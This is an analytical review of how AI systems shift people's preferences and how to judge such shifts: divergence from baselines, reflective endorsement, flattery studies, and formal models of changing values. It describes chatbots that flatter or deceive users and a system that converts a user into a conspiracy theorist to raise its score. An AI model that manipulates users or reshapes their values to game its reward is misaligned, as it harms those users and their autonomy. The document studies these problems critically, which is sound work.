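In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (people could choose both). Neither share changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. This shift could be a relief for a man who has nobody to talk to, but a serious loss for a woman who stops confiding in her sister. The trial didn't track whom people actually turned to.

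A small divergence can also be serious. Suppose a man who has recovered from a gambling addiction becomes more likely to choose to gamble on a given evening, with the chance rising from 0 to 2%. The divergence is 0.02, a fifth of the feed's, but he could lose his house. The measure gives a one-percentage-point shift towards gambling the same weight as one towards reading.

A person's expected course may itself be bad. If a smoker would have smoked for another thirty years, an app that helps her quit causes a large divergence, and penalizing divergence would train the app not to help her. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Carroll and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build therapy chatbots and educational assistants.

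### When nobody lives without AI

Divergence can only be measured against a baseline, so it depends on the baseline even more than harm does. How people behave without AI is becoming hard to observe. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how AI affects programmers' productivity, but it considers its results unreliable because so many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Shi and colleagues' trial had no group without AI, so it compares one use of ChatGPT with another.

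Taking the technology away doesn't necessarily restore the baseline. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users of X in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm made people's political opinions more conservative. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that nearly 5,000 users took part and that the effects persisted after people went back to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that one reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following. A researcher who studied the algorithm only by switching it off could find almost no divergence and wrongly conclude that it had never had an effect.

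The random recommender isn't a convincing substitute, because people without one would ask their friends or buy a newspaper, and neither is random. A deeper problem is that AI also affects people who don't use it. If a pupil never uses AI but her teachers, textbooks and friends all rely on it, her development doesn't show what life without AI would be like. A world in which nobody had invented AI is too remote to predict. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice, and reply that designers should be especially cautious where it is, which is sensible but doesn't supply a baseline.

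A company can always use a product's previous version as a definite baseline, but this comparison can miss small changes that add up. If each of ten versions moves users 0.05 from where the last one left them, every version looks harmless, but the users may end up 0.50 from where they began.

### Divergence as an alarm

In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues claim only that shifts far from the safe ones deserve investigation. Most of these objections assume that a large divergence is supposed to prove that something is wrong. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts is complete, so the method will flag some harmless recommenders. On this view, flagging the tutor is a false alarm, and a reviewer approves the product after seeing that a girl has learned to enjoy maths.

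Divergence has advantages as a warning sign. A company that tracks only engagement would count it as a success if its AI completely overwrote someone's preferences, as long as the person kept clicking. Asking users may not help, because they may not notice the change. Participants in Teng and colleagues' study rated the chatbot that was trying to change their minds as no more convincing than the neutral one, and the comparison with neutral conversations revealed the influence. A company can also estimate divergence before release, when problems are easier to fix, without first deciding what its users ought to want.

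This defence doesn't extend to training. A penalty on distance applies without anyone reviewing whether a change is good, so it discourages the good tutor as well as the bad feed. The constrained objective forbids both. Designers could add "learning to enjoy maths" to the list of safe shifts, but they would then be relying on a reason other than distance to think it good for the student.

False alarms waste a reviewer's time, but the alarm would also miss the recovering gambler. The obvious remedy is to set a much lower threshold for changes involving gambling or self-harm than for changes in school subjects. Whoever sets those thresholds needs some view of what is bad for people, and measuring divergence was meant to avoid that need. A minimal view may be enough, since people who disagree about the good life can usually agree that a relapse into addiction is bad.

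## Endorsement on reflection

We can't use divergence to tell the good maths tutor from the harmful video feed, and an outsider who tries to tell them apart has to decide what is good for the girl. The endorsement test leaves that decision to her, because the result depends on whether she would approve of how each product changed her if she thought about it carefully with good information.

Anyone who applies the test has to settle four details:

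- Whose judgment counts: the girl as she is, or an imagined version of her who knows more and reasons better.
- What she knows: perhaps only that she watches more videos than she used to, or also how the feed selects them and what she would otherwise have done with her evenings.
- How long she thinks: a second, while she taps a star rating, or a week in which she can talk it over with friends.
- When she judges: beforehand, when she can't yet know what it is like to love maths, or afterwards, when the tutor or the feed may have shaped her answer.

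The verdict can depend on when the person is asked. A man who has just spent two hours with an AI companion might give it five stars, then say a week later that he wishes he had phoned his brother instead. Both judgments are his own, but the later one is more plausibly reflective. If he has learned nothing new since, though, it may only show a change of mood.

### Second-order desires and ideal advisers

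In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that craving to determine what he does, while a willing addict is glad to have the craving. Second-order desires are a kind of meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they should form. By Frankfurt's standard, a man who keeps scrolling through a feed while wishing he had no urge to scroll is acting on a desire he rejects.

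In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the whole person wants. AI products make this objection more pressing, because a companion app could make a user both want its company and be glad that he wants it. Frankfurt's standard also doesn't require the person to be well informed. A willing addict may be willing only because he doesn't know what the drug is doing to him.

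Ideal-adviser theories add the condition that the person reflecting is fully informed. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton proposes that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want him to want clear fluids.

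The informed version of a person acts as an adviser because copying what she would do herself would sometimes be a mistake. Someone who already knows what is wrong with her has no reason to order a blood test, but she would advise her uninformed self to have one. Christian Tarsney (2024) gives this type of case in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* as his reason for switching from an ideal example to an ideal adviser in his own test.

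Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein brought a similar idea into public policy with *Nudge* (2008), which defends nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". They also describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Nobody has ever met those conditions, so the standard again depends partly on how an imaginary version of the person would judge, not only on what people say.

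### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney weakens the idealisation so that researchers could put real people in the required position, or close to it. He says that a person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question or choice if she meets two requirements:

1. She "has been presented with all available information that is relevant" to it.
2. She "has been given time for deliberation that is adequate relative to the difficulty" of it.

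Available information means information that humanity as a whole can access, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that the person reflecting on it reasons well or draws the right conclusions. If he did, someone would have to decide what counts as reasoning well, and AI developers could then promote their own views in the name of rationality.

Tarsney defines an AI system's statement as manipulative if it tends to move the listener's behaviour "further away from the behavior that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions", and as deceptive if it tends to do the same to her beliefs. She would endorse a behaviour or belief if, under those conditions, she would judge it rational or otherwise appropriate in her actual circumstances. Other authors define manipulation by its method, but Tarsney considers only its effect. If people follow an assistant's advice without thinking,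 that isn't manipulation as long as they would endorse the result.

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability she gives to "yes" before the conversation, p′ the probability she gives afterwards, and q the probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The conversation misled her if:

|p′ − q| > |p − q|

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that a supplement would help her sleep, but would think 50% if she had studied all the evidence. If a chatbot raises her estimate to 80%, the distance from the belief she would endorse grows from 20 points to 30, so the formula counts her as misled. If it raises her estimate to 65%, the distance shrinks to 15 points, so the formula doesn't count her as misled, even though she is now too optimistic. The formula resembles the divergence measures, but it measures distance from the belief she would endorse rather than the one she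 would have held without AI. It can therefore distinguish changes that bring her closer to the endorsed belief from changes that take her further away, which the divergence measures can't.

Choices are harder to place on a scale, so Tarsney only ranks them. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make a person choose something she would consider worse, from the semi-ideal position, than what she would have chosen without it. The test can therefore give different results for a belief and a choice. An exercise app that exaggerates the short-term health benefits of running deceives its users, but if a user would still endorse running once she knew the facts, the app has not manipulated her choice.

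| Version | Who judges | With what information | After how much thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | The actual person | Whatever they have | Enough to form a view of their own desires |
| Railton | An idealised version of the person | Full information | As much as needed, without errors |
| Thaler and Sunstein | The person, partly idealised | Complete information | Full attention and unlimited ability |
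| Tarsney | The actual person in better conditions | All relevant information that is publicly available | Adequate for the difficulty of the question |

### How AI developers use the test

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its chatbot, Claude, to have, applies the test to dependence on AI. It accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so relying on Claude is fine, but it may not be fine if they have said they want to improve their skills. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to give that support while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of it.

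Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026, and in late November its website still described the document as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. The passage on reliance doesn't specify how much information the person should have or how long they should reflect. In practice, Claude has to guess from a conversation that may be only a few lines long what the user would endorse. Askell and colleagues also direct Claude to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, which treats flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive. This is a sensible safeguard against bad guesses, but it means the user's own judgment isn't the only standard.

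OpenAI gives more weight to what people ask for. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, though OpenAI also wants its models to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. One of the five values in the new version is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

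In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the spec's passage on reflection, which concerns a user who wants to send an angry email and might later regret it. The model may raise considerations that could change the user's mind, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

That restriction is a good one. With it, a mistaken prediction only briefly irritates the user, whereas an assistant that softened the email without saying so would have replaced the user's choice with its own guess. But the email is an easy case because the assistant can ask the user, while a recommender feed makes thousands of selections without consulting anyone. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

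### Approval in the moment

Companies usually collect users' approval through a thumbs-up or a star rating, which is far easier than finding out what users think on reflection. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) uses experiments on flattering advice to show how misleading such ratings can be.

The researchers first compared 11 leading language models with people. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One set of prompts came from 2,000 posts to a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

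Three experiments then tested what flattery does to people. In two of them, a total of 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of the forum's conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point (25%) more "in the right" on a 7-point scale than the others did, and were about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts.

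The experiments mostly measured intentions, but participants' letters to the other person are closer to actual behaviour. In these letters, about 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet people rated the flattering advice 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude. Users gave higher ratings to chats with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

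Participants couldn't easily correct for the flattery because they didn't recognise it. They considered the flattering and critical chatbots equally objective, according to Stanford. One reason may be that the models seldom said outright that the user was right. For example, one man asked whether he had been wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model replied that his actions seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

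Telling people that advice comes from an AI system doesn't protect them from flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues labelled the same replies as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the replies labelled as AI less, but flattery influenced them just as much. The "good information" that reflection requires therefore has to include how the system tends to answer, as well as the fact that it is an AI.

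The results show that people's ratings of advice can rise while they become less willing to make amends, so a company can't use high ratings as evidence of endorsement on reflection. But the experiments don't show that participants would have rejected the flattery on reflection. Participants gave their ratings straight after the exchange, and some of those who discussed real conflicts may well have been in the right. The experiments also had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval, so part of the difference could come from critical chatbots making people too apologetic.

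### Whether the idealised self is a stranger

Ideal-adviser theories claim to respect a person's own point of view, but a fully informed adviser may no longer share it. David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that to compare possible lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But remembering other lives makes some lives impossible to know this way. If a woman has spent her whole life in a small religious community, for example, her experience of it depends partly on never having known anything else. Sobel also suggested that such an experienced adviser might find the actual person's life so limited that the person would seem better off dead.

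Connie Rosati (1995) argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that becoming fully informed would change a person's character and concerns, so the actual person could reasonably ask why she should care what this other person wants for her. If an AI assistant steered the woman out of her community because a fully informed version of her would leave, it could hardly claim to be following her own wishes.

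Railton's version partly answers this objection, because the adviser has to consider what to want for the actual person in her actual situation. This rules out advice that suits only someone with the adviser's knowledge and tastes, but it doesn't explain why the actual person should defer to the adviser.

Tarsney's test does better because the deliberation it requires changes the person less. Someone who spends an evening reading about a sleep supplement is still much the same person afterwards. But adequate deliberation about whether to leave a religion or have a child might take years and could change her a great deal. The test is therefore most reliable for minor questions and less reliable for the decisions where an AI system's influence would be most serious.

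### Whether there is a preference to find

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that reflection uncovers anything. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that behavioural economists picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to work out what that agent wants by stripping away the shell's mistakes. The three see no good psychological evidence that this agent exists.

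Suppose a woman chooses cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front and fruit when it puts fruit there. She knows what both are, has plenty of time and reasons correctly both times. There may be no further fact about which one she really prefers. Similarly, one music feed might lead a man to love jazz when another would have led him to love folk, and he might sincerely endorse either result.

Sunstein replied to Sugden in *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018). He pointed out that people often have clear preferences in advance, as when a driver types an address into a navigation app, and that others know they lack self-control and welcome help. He accepted that when a nudge shapes what people later prefer, their own judgment may support more than one option.

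This concession limits the test, but the test is still useful. The man with no settled preference between jazz and folk may firmly reject a feed that keeps him awake until three in the morning. Endorsement is therefore better for ruling out bad influences than for ranking acceptable ones. If someone would have endorsed the opposite change just as readily, their endorsement is weak evidence that the change benefited them.

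In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden himself proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they may turn out to want. For AI products, this would favour letting Alice turn on a setting that refuses fast food orders over predicting that she would want that setting. This approach works well for people who ask for help, but it does little for those who don't notice that a product is changing them.

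### How the questioner affects the answer

A person with settled values may still reach different conclusions depending on how the facts are presented. David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, observed that the same information can be conveyed in words, pictures or statistics, and that each may move a person differently, so "full information" doesn't determine a single response. Thinking harder may not help much either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts, even when they were encouraged to reflect.

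It is reasonable to ask people about a change in several ways and trust only answers that stay much the same. Suppose 70% of a feed's users approve of its effect on them when a survey first mentions the hobbies they discovered, but only 35% do when it first mentions the sleep they lost. Many users probably have no stable view. If the figures were 85% and 80%, the wording would matter much less.

AI creates a further difficulty because people increasingly use chatbots to help them reflect. The participants who discussed a real conflict with a chatbot for eight rounds thought about their own conduct for longer than most people would. The flattering chatbot made them more confident in themselves, and participants often described such chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". An assistant that helped Alice reflect on her diet could similarly lead her to endorse almost anything by choosing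 which considerations to raise.

Tarsney discusses a proposal by Evans and colleagues (2021) that users should ask the AI system itself whether a day of independent research would change their minds. If the system avoids careless falsehoods, its answer would expose many misleading statements. Tarsney thinks this is useful but insufficient, since people reading an advertisement can't ask follow-up questions and a capable system might discourage users from asking the right ones.

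Tarsney therefore proposes separate "defensive systems", which would check AI-generated statements and add missing context. Developers could train them by rewarding comments that move people towards the conclusions those people reach after sustained inquiry. He would also require anyone who publishes AI-generated content to disclose the exact model, the prompt and the unedited output. He accepts that a defensive system could itself steer people, and says governments should make such systems compulsory only with very strong assurances that the training was politically neutral, for example because the human feedback came from a random sample of the population. Competing systems from different organisations would offer some protection, since users could see where the systems disagreed.

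### Approximating reflection in practice

Researchers could run Tarsney's test directly by comparing what people believe or choose before and after hearing from the AI system with what they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as the researchers can arrange. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model. Companies can cheaply produce customised versions of a model, so testing each one this way isn't feasible, and researchers have to use substitutes that take less work.

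A delayed survey is the simplest way to check whether people endorse a change on reflection. The UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, for example, followed people up two to three weeks later. A delay lets excitement fade and gives people time to see some of the consequences. But the survey gives them no information about how the system influenced them, so someone who never noticed the system's flattery will probably still approve of the change.

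In informed re-choice, researchers tell people what influenced them and what the alternatives were, then let them choose again. The debriefing in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments came close to this. It more than reversed the rise in belief in the conspiracies, which suggests that most of the rise depended on participants not knowing the facts. However, the chatbot that gave the rebuttal was also trying to persuade them.

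A control group helps to separate the effect of the information from ordinary changes of mind. Suppose a company tells a randomly chosen half of its users that a chatbot agrees with users far more often than a friend would, then asks everyone whether they would follow the chatbot's advice again. If 80% of the uninformed half say yes and only 50% of the informed half do, then about 30 points of the approval depended on users not knowing how often the chatbot agrees. Some informed users may just be saying what they think the company expects, so it would be better to offer both groups a real choice between that chatbot and a more critical one.

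The third substitute is regret, which medical researchers measure with the Decision Regret Scale, a five-item questionnaire that asks patients, among other things, whether they would make the same choice again. Regret is useful evidence when people can see what they gave up, as when someone regrets an evening spent scrolling through a feed. It is less useful when the outcome depended on luck, since a patient may regret a sensible operation that went badly. The absence of regret is even weaker evidence. Alice has no regrets because the assistant that changed her course also removed the worry that might have made her regret the change.

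## When the change alters who does the endorsing

Alice's case is an example of a general problem for endorsement: an influence can change the values a person would use to judge it.

### Manufactured desires

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. You then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You can always satisfy it immediately, because the person who addicted you keeps you supplied.

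If your life goes better the more of your desires are satisfied, with stronger desires counting for more, then the injection benefits you. You would prefer not to be an addict and you always regret becoming one, but the satisfied daily desires outweigh the regret. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible. A company would reach a similar conclusion if it judged an app by how many of its users' urges the app satisfied, since the company could raise the score by creating more urges.

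Someone in agony would rather not have the desire for it to stop, but that desire surely counts, so we can't ignore every desire that a person would rather not have. Parfit instead counts only global preferences, which concern a person's life, or some part of it, as a whole. Both before and after the injection that makes you an addict, you prefer not to be one, so on this view the injection doesn't benefit you.

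This answer works only if you continue to regret the addiction. If the drug also made you glad to be an addict, your global preferences before and after taking it would conflict. In a milder example, Parfit can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would regret neither choice. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He therefore compares how glad he would be in each case. That works for choosing between these evenings, but if an AI companion can make its users intensely glad of its company, the comparison favours whichever product produces the most gladness.

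### A model of changing values

Carroll and colleagues built their 2024 model to study this problem. At each step, an AI system takes an action that can affect both the world and the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that influences how the person evaluates events. Each θ has its own scoring function, R_θ, so one event can have several scores, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to use. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by every scoring function the person might come to have.

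In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook.

| System's action | Score by Bob's original values | Score by his values as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

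Suppose developers train the system to maximise the sum of Bob's scores, where each step is scored by the values he holds at that step. Doing nothing scores 10 per step. Showing him conspiracy content scores −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one. After two steps, the totals are 20 for doing nothing and 0 for conspiracy content, but after three they are 30 and 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

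One might object that Bob's original score should be much lower than −100 if the conversion will last. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own score to compensate, and neither version would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that different versions of a person rate things on the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where the change is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average score afterwards would be higher than any policy could achieve without it.

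### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once exercise has energised her, those scores change to 100 and −100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she will be too tired to want it.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, although some would find the nudge paternalistic. But the two cases have the same scores, so a formula that uses only the scores has to treat them alike. Designers could try to add the missing information, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that they could collect it all.

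One relevant difference is that conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs, whereas Diana learns how exercise makes her feel. Tarsney's test can reflect this difference, because the converted Bob might well withdraw his approval if he had all the evidence and time to consider it. The test helps less when nobody is mistaken about the facts, as when a man who used to love parties comes to prefer quiet evenings.

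### Which self to trust

The case of Derek, the would-be poet, comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). From age 7 to 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost interest. He did lose interest, though he thought no less of poetry, and most people would doubt that his old wish gives him a reason to write poems now. Derek, by contrast, still has the ambition, but once he is a poet he scores each further step at −10.

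The table shows what a system would do if developers trained it on the values of different selves. Bob starts out disliking conspiracies and Diana starts out tired.

| Whose values count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current self at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| The final self | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then lets him stop at the last step | Nudges her |
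| The initial self | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet and keeps him one | Leaves her on the sofa |
| The current self, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet and keeps him one | Leaves her on the sofa |

People often understand a choice better afterwards, which seems a good reason to trust the final self. But doing so gives the earlier selves no say, so converting Bob is rewarded from the first step. Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings do something similar, since people rate a reply after reading it, when flattery may already have affected them. In Derek's case, the system keeps him writing poetry he dislikes and releases him just before the end, so that he once again admires poets when he judges the outcome.

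Kanwal and Tran's formal version of reflective endorsement has the same difficulty. It depends on whether the person at the end of the period would have preferred some readily available alternative, and the converted Bob would not have preferred one. They also require "inner coherence", meaning that a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values shouldn't conflict too much. This wouldn't protect Bob either, because a fanatic can be more coherent than someone with doubts.

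Using the initial self prevents the system from raising its score by changing the values that determine it, but still pushes Derek into a life he hates. It can also lock people into the values they have when training starts. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep him one, and win him back if he drifts away. Retraining on newer preferences may not help, because he would repeat the preferences that the system has preserved. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that a personal assistant that learns only from past preferences gives the user's future selves no weight.

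A short-sighted system won't accept a loss now for a gain later, which protects Bob. But some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets more clicks today and leaves people disillusioned with the recommendations tomorrow, and only a system that plans further ahead would take that into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. A short-sighted system would also be a poor tutor, because it couldn't plan a lesson that takes several steps to work.

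Developers could instead choose one privileged self whose values always count, such as the original Bob or the energised Diana. This gives acceptable results if they choose well, but they have to decide which self is right, a decision the endorsement test was supposed to leave to the person. Even a privileged self can judge its own future badly, as the ambitious Derek does. The natural-shifts and constrained objectives don't rely on the values of a self that the system has created, but they do depend on how the person would have developed without the system.

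### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing between selves. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total score according to that self's values. Among the policies that pass, the system should pick one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another.

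The rule protects Bob because his original self objects to the conspiracy content. But it also rules out the nudge that would get Diana off her sofa, because her tired self objects to it. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and is often the only option that does. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is a reasonable response to a conspiracy feed but seems too strict for a personal trainer.

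The rule is stricter than it looks, because a self counts as reachable if any policy could produce it. Suppose an AI tutor could make a girl despise learning by deliberately teaching badly. That version of her would prefer no tutoring, so her veto would block good teaching too, even though that version will never exist if the tutor teaches well. A more persuasive system could create more selves, so the rule would allow it to do less.

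Unanimity can also permit too much. In another of their examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one. An AI system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. Every version of him prefers drinking two units to one, so the rule permits the policy. But his own daily score falls from −1 to −5, since he is now anxious and still short of his target. The rule doesn't count this loss because each self rates only how much he drinks, not being made anxious.

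### Weighting the selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and anticipated future selves.

We can try this on Bob. By his original values, each step of conspiracy content is 110 points worse than doing nothing, and by his converted values it is 200 points better. If w is the weight on his original self and 1 − w the weight on his converted self, then showing him the content wins whenever:

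200(1 − w) > 110w

This holds for any w below about 0.65, so under equal weights, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist counts as the better outcome. We can protect him only by giving his original self more than 65% of the weight, but the trainer may nudge Diana only if her tired self gets less than 65%. Someone therefore has to judge which changes are good before setting the weights. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, similarly concludes that how much future preferences should count is a normative question that AI can't answer, however well it predicts them.

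Parfit gives one reason to weigh a person's present and future values unequally. In an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If these were only tastes, he might sensibly keep his options open. But if he thinks his later values are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his present ones. This supports Bob if he asks a system to protect him from views he rejects. Once converted, however, Bob could use the same argument to defend his new views, and an assistant would still have to choose between his old and new views.

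Parfit's case of a nineteenth-century Russian is closer to Alice's. A young socialist will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will give it away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. In middle age he changes his mind and tells her that he releases her from the promise. Most people think that anyone of sound mind can release another person from a promise made to them. But Parfit suggests that the wife might still feel bound, because she made the promise to a young man who, in a sense, no longer exists.

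Alice's assistant helped to cause her change of heart, whereas the wife didn't cause her husband's. If the assistant had followed Alice's instructions and she had later grown tired of the diet, she could reasonably have cancelled her request. Cancelling it counts for much less when the assistant has spent months soothing away the worry that led her to make it.

### Changes a person can't preview

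Some changes are hard to judge beforehand even when nobody is manipulating anyone. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that certain experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they value. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. A woman who loves going out may come to prefer evenings at home with her child, and she can't know in advance what that will be like. An assistant that protected her present values from every such change would prevent her from growing.

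Villiger argues that AI can't supply the information she lacks by predicting how she would feel as a parent. Data about other parents show only what people like her came to value, and data about her own past don't cover parenthood. Even with a perfect prediction, she wouldn't know how much weight to give the person she would become.

Predictions can also come true because people change to match them. If someone only moderately enjoys a film, a streaming service can recommend something different or keep recommending similar films until the person comes to like them. Repeated exposure tends to increase liking, so the second approach could make the service's predictions more accurate.

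Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about the value of the experience. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their children exist. This objection is strong for AI companions, because a man may be sincerely glad of his companion even if he would have been better off never meeting it. Similarly, someone can be glad of a friend they made in hospital even though it wasn't good to fall ill.

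### Aspiration and adaptation

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who work towards values they don't yet fully hold. A student might take a music class because she senses there is more in classical music than she can hear, and wants to become someone who can hear it. She is trying to get from her present taste to a future one, so she isn't guided by either alone.

This separates Bob from Diana if Diana asked the trainer to help her become someone who enjoys exercise. The nudges then support a project of hers, whereas Bob never set out to become a conspiracy theorist. It also suggests helping Derek try poetry and letting him stop when he finds he hates it. But many good changes happen without such a project, as when a girl who only wanted to pass her exam ends up loving maths. An aspiration can also be harmful, as when a lonely teenager tries to stop needing friends.

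People may also change by settling for what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Elster objects that the fox neither chose nor noticed the process that changed his taste, unlike someone who deliberately learns to want what is available. Donald Bruckner replied in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own endorsement distinguishes the good ones. The example of an injured runner who comes to prefer swimming seems to support him.

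Bruckner's test is less convincing when the endorsement may have adapted along with the preference. Suppose a man who finds conversation difficult comes to prefer an AI companion to other people, and says he is happy with that. He may have discovered what suits him, or he may have given up on human company. His response to a neighbour's dinner invitation would help show which, because if he had given up, he would probably want company more once it was easier to find.

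*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that a worthwhile commitment should be revisable, and warns that an AI system could serve someone's stated aim while gradually reducing their ability to change it. Researchers could partly check for this, without deciding what the man really wants, by asking whether he still has friends to call and whether he could stop using the app without great distress.

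### Preferences about being changed

Another approach is to ask people how they are willing to be changed, as well as whether they like the result. Franklin and colleagues argue that we need these meta-preferences even to define endorsement on reflection. Such definitions usually require calm, unhurried thought, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, so requiring calm already assumes one view of how preferences should form. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

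*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that attempts to influence users were the most disliked AI behaviour, and 18% of respondents opposed them. They wanted to make their own decisions and wanted AI to be impartial. The other 82% would not necessarily accept such influence.

Meta-preferences could separate cases that the scores can't, because people who disagree about an outcome can still agree about a method. The original Bob and the converted Bob disagree about conspiracy theories, but both might object to a system that selected content to change his mind. Whether tired or energised, Diana might accept reminders to exercise but reject false claims about her health. To use meta-preferences this way, developers need to know how a change happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that an AI system should follow a change in moral preferences that came from careful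 deliberation, but perhaps not one that occurred because the person stopped considering all the information.

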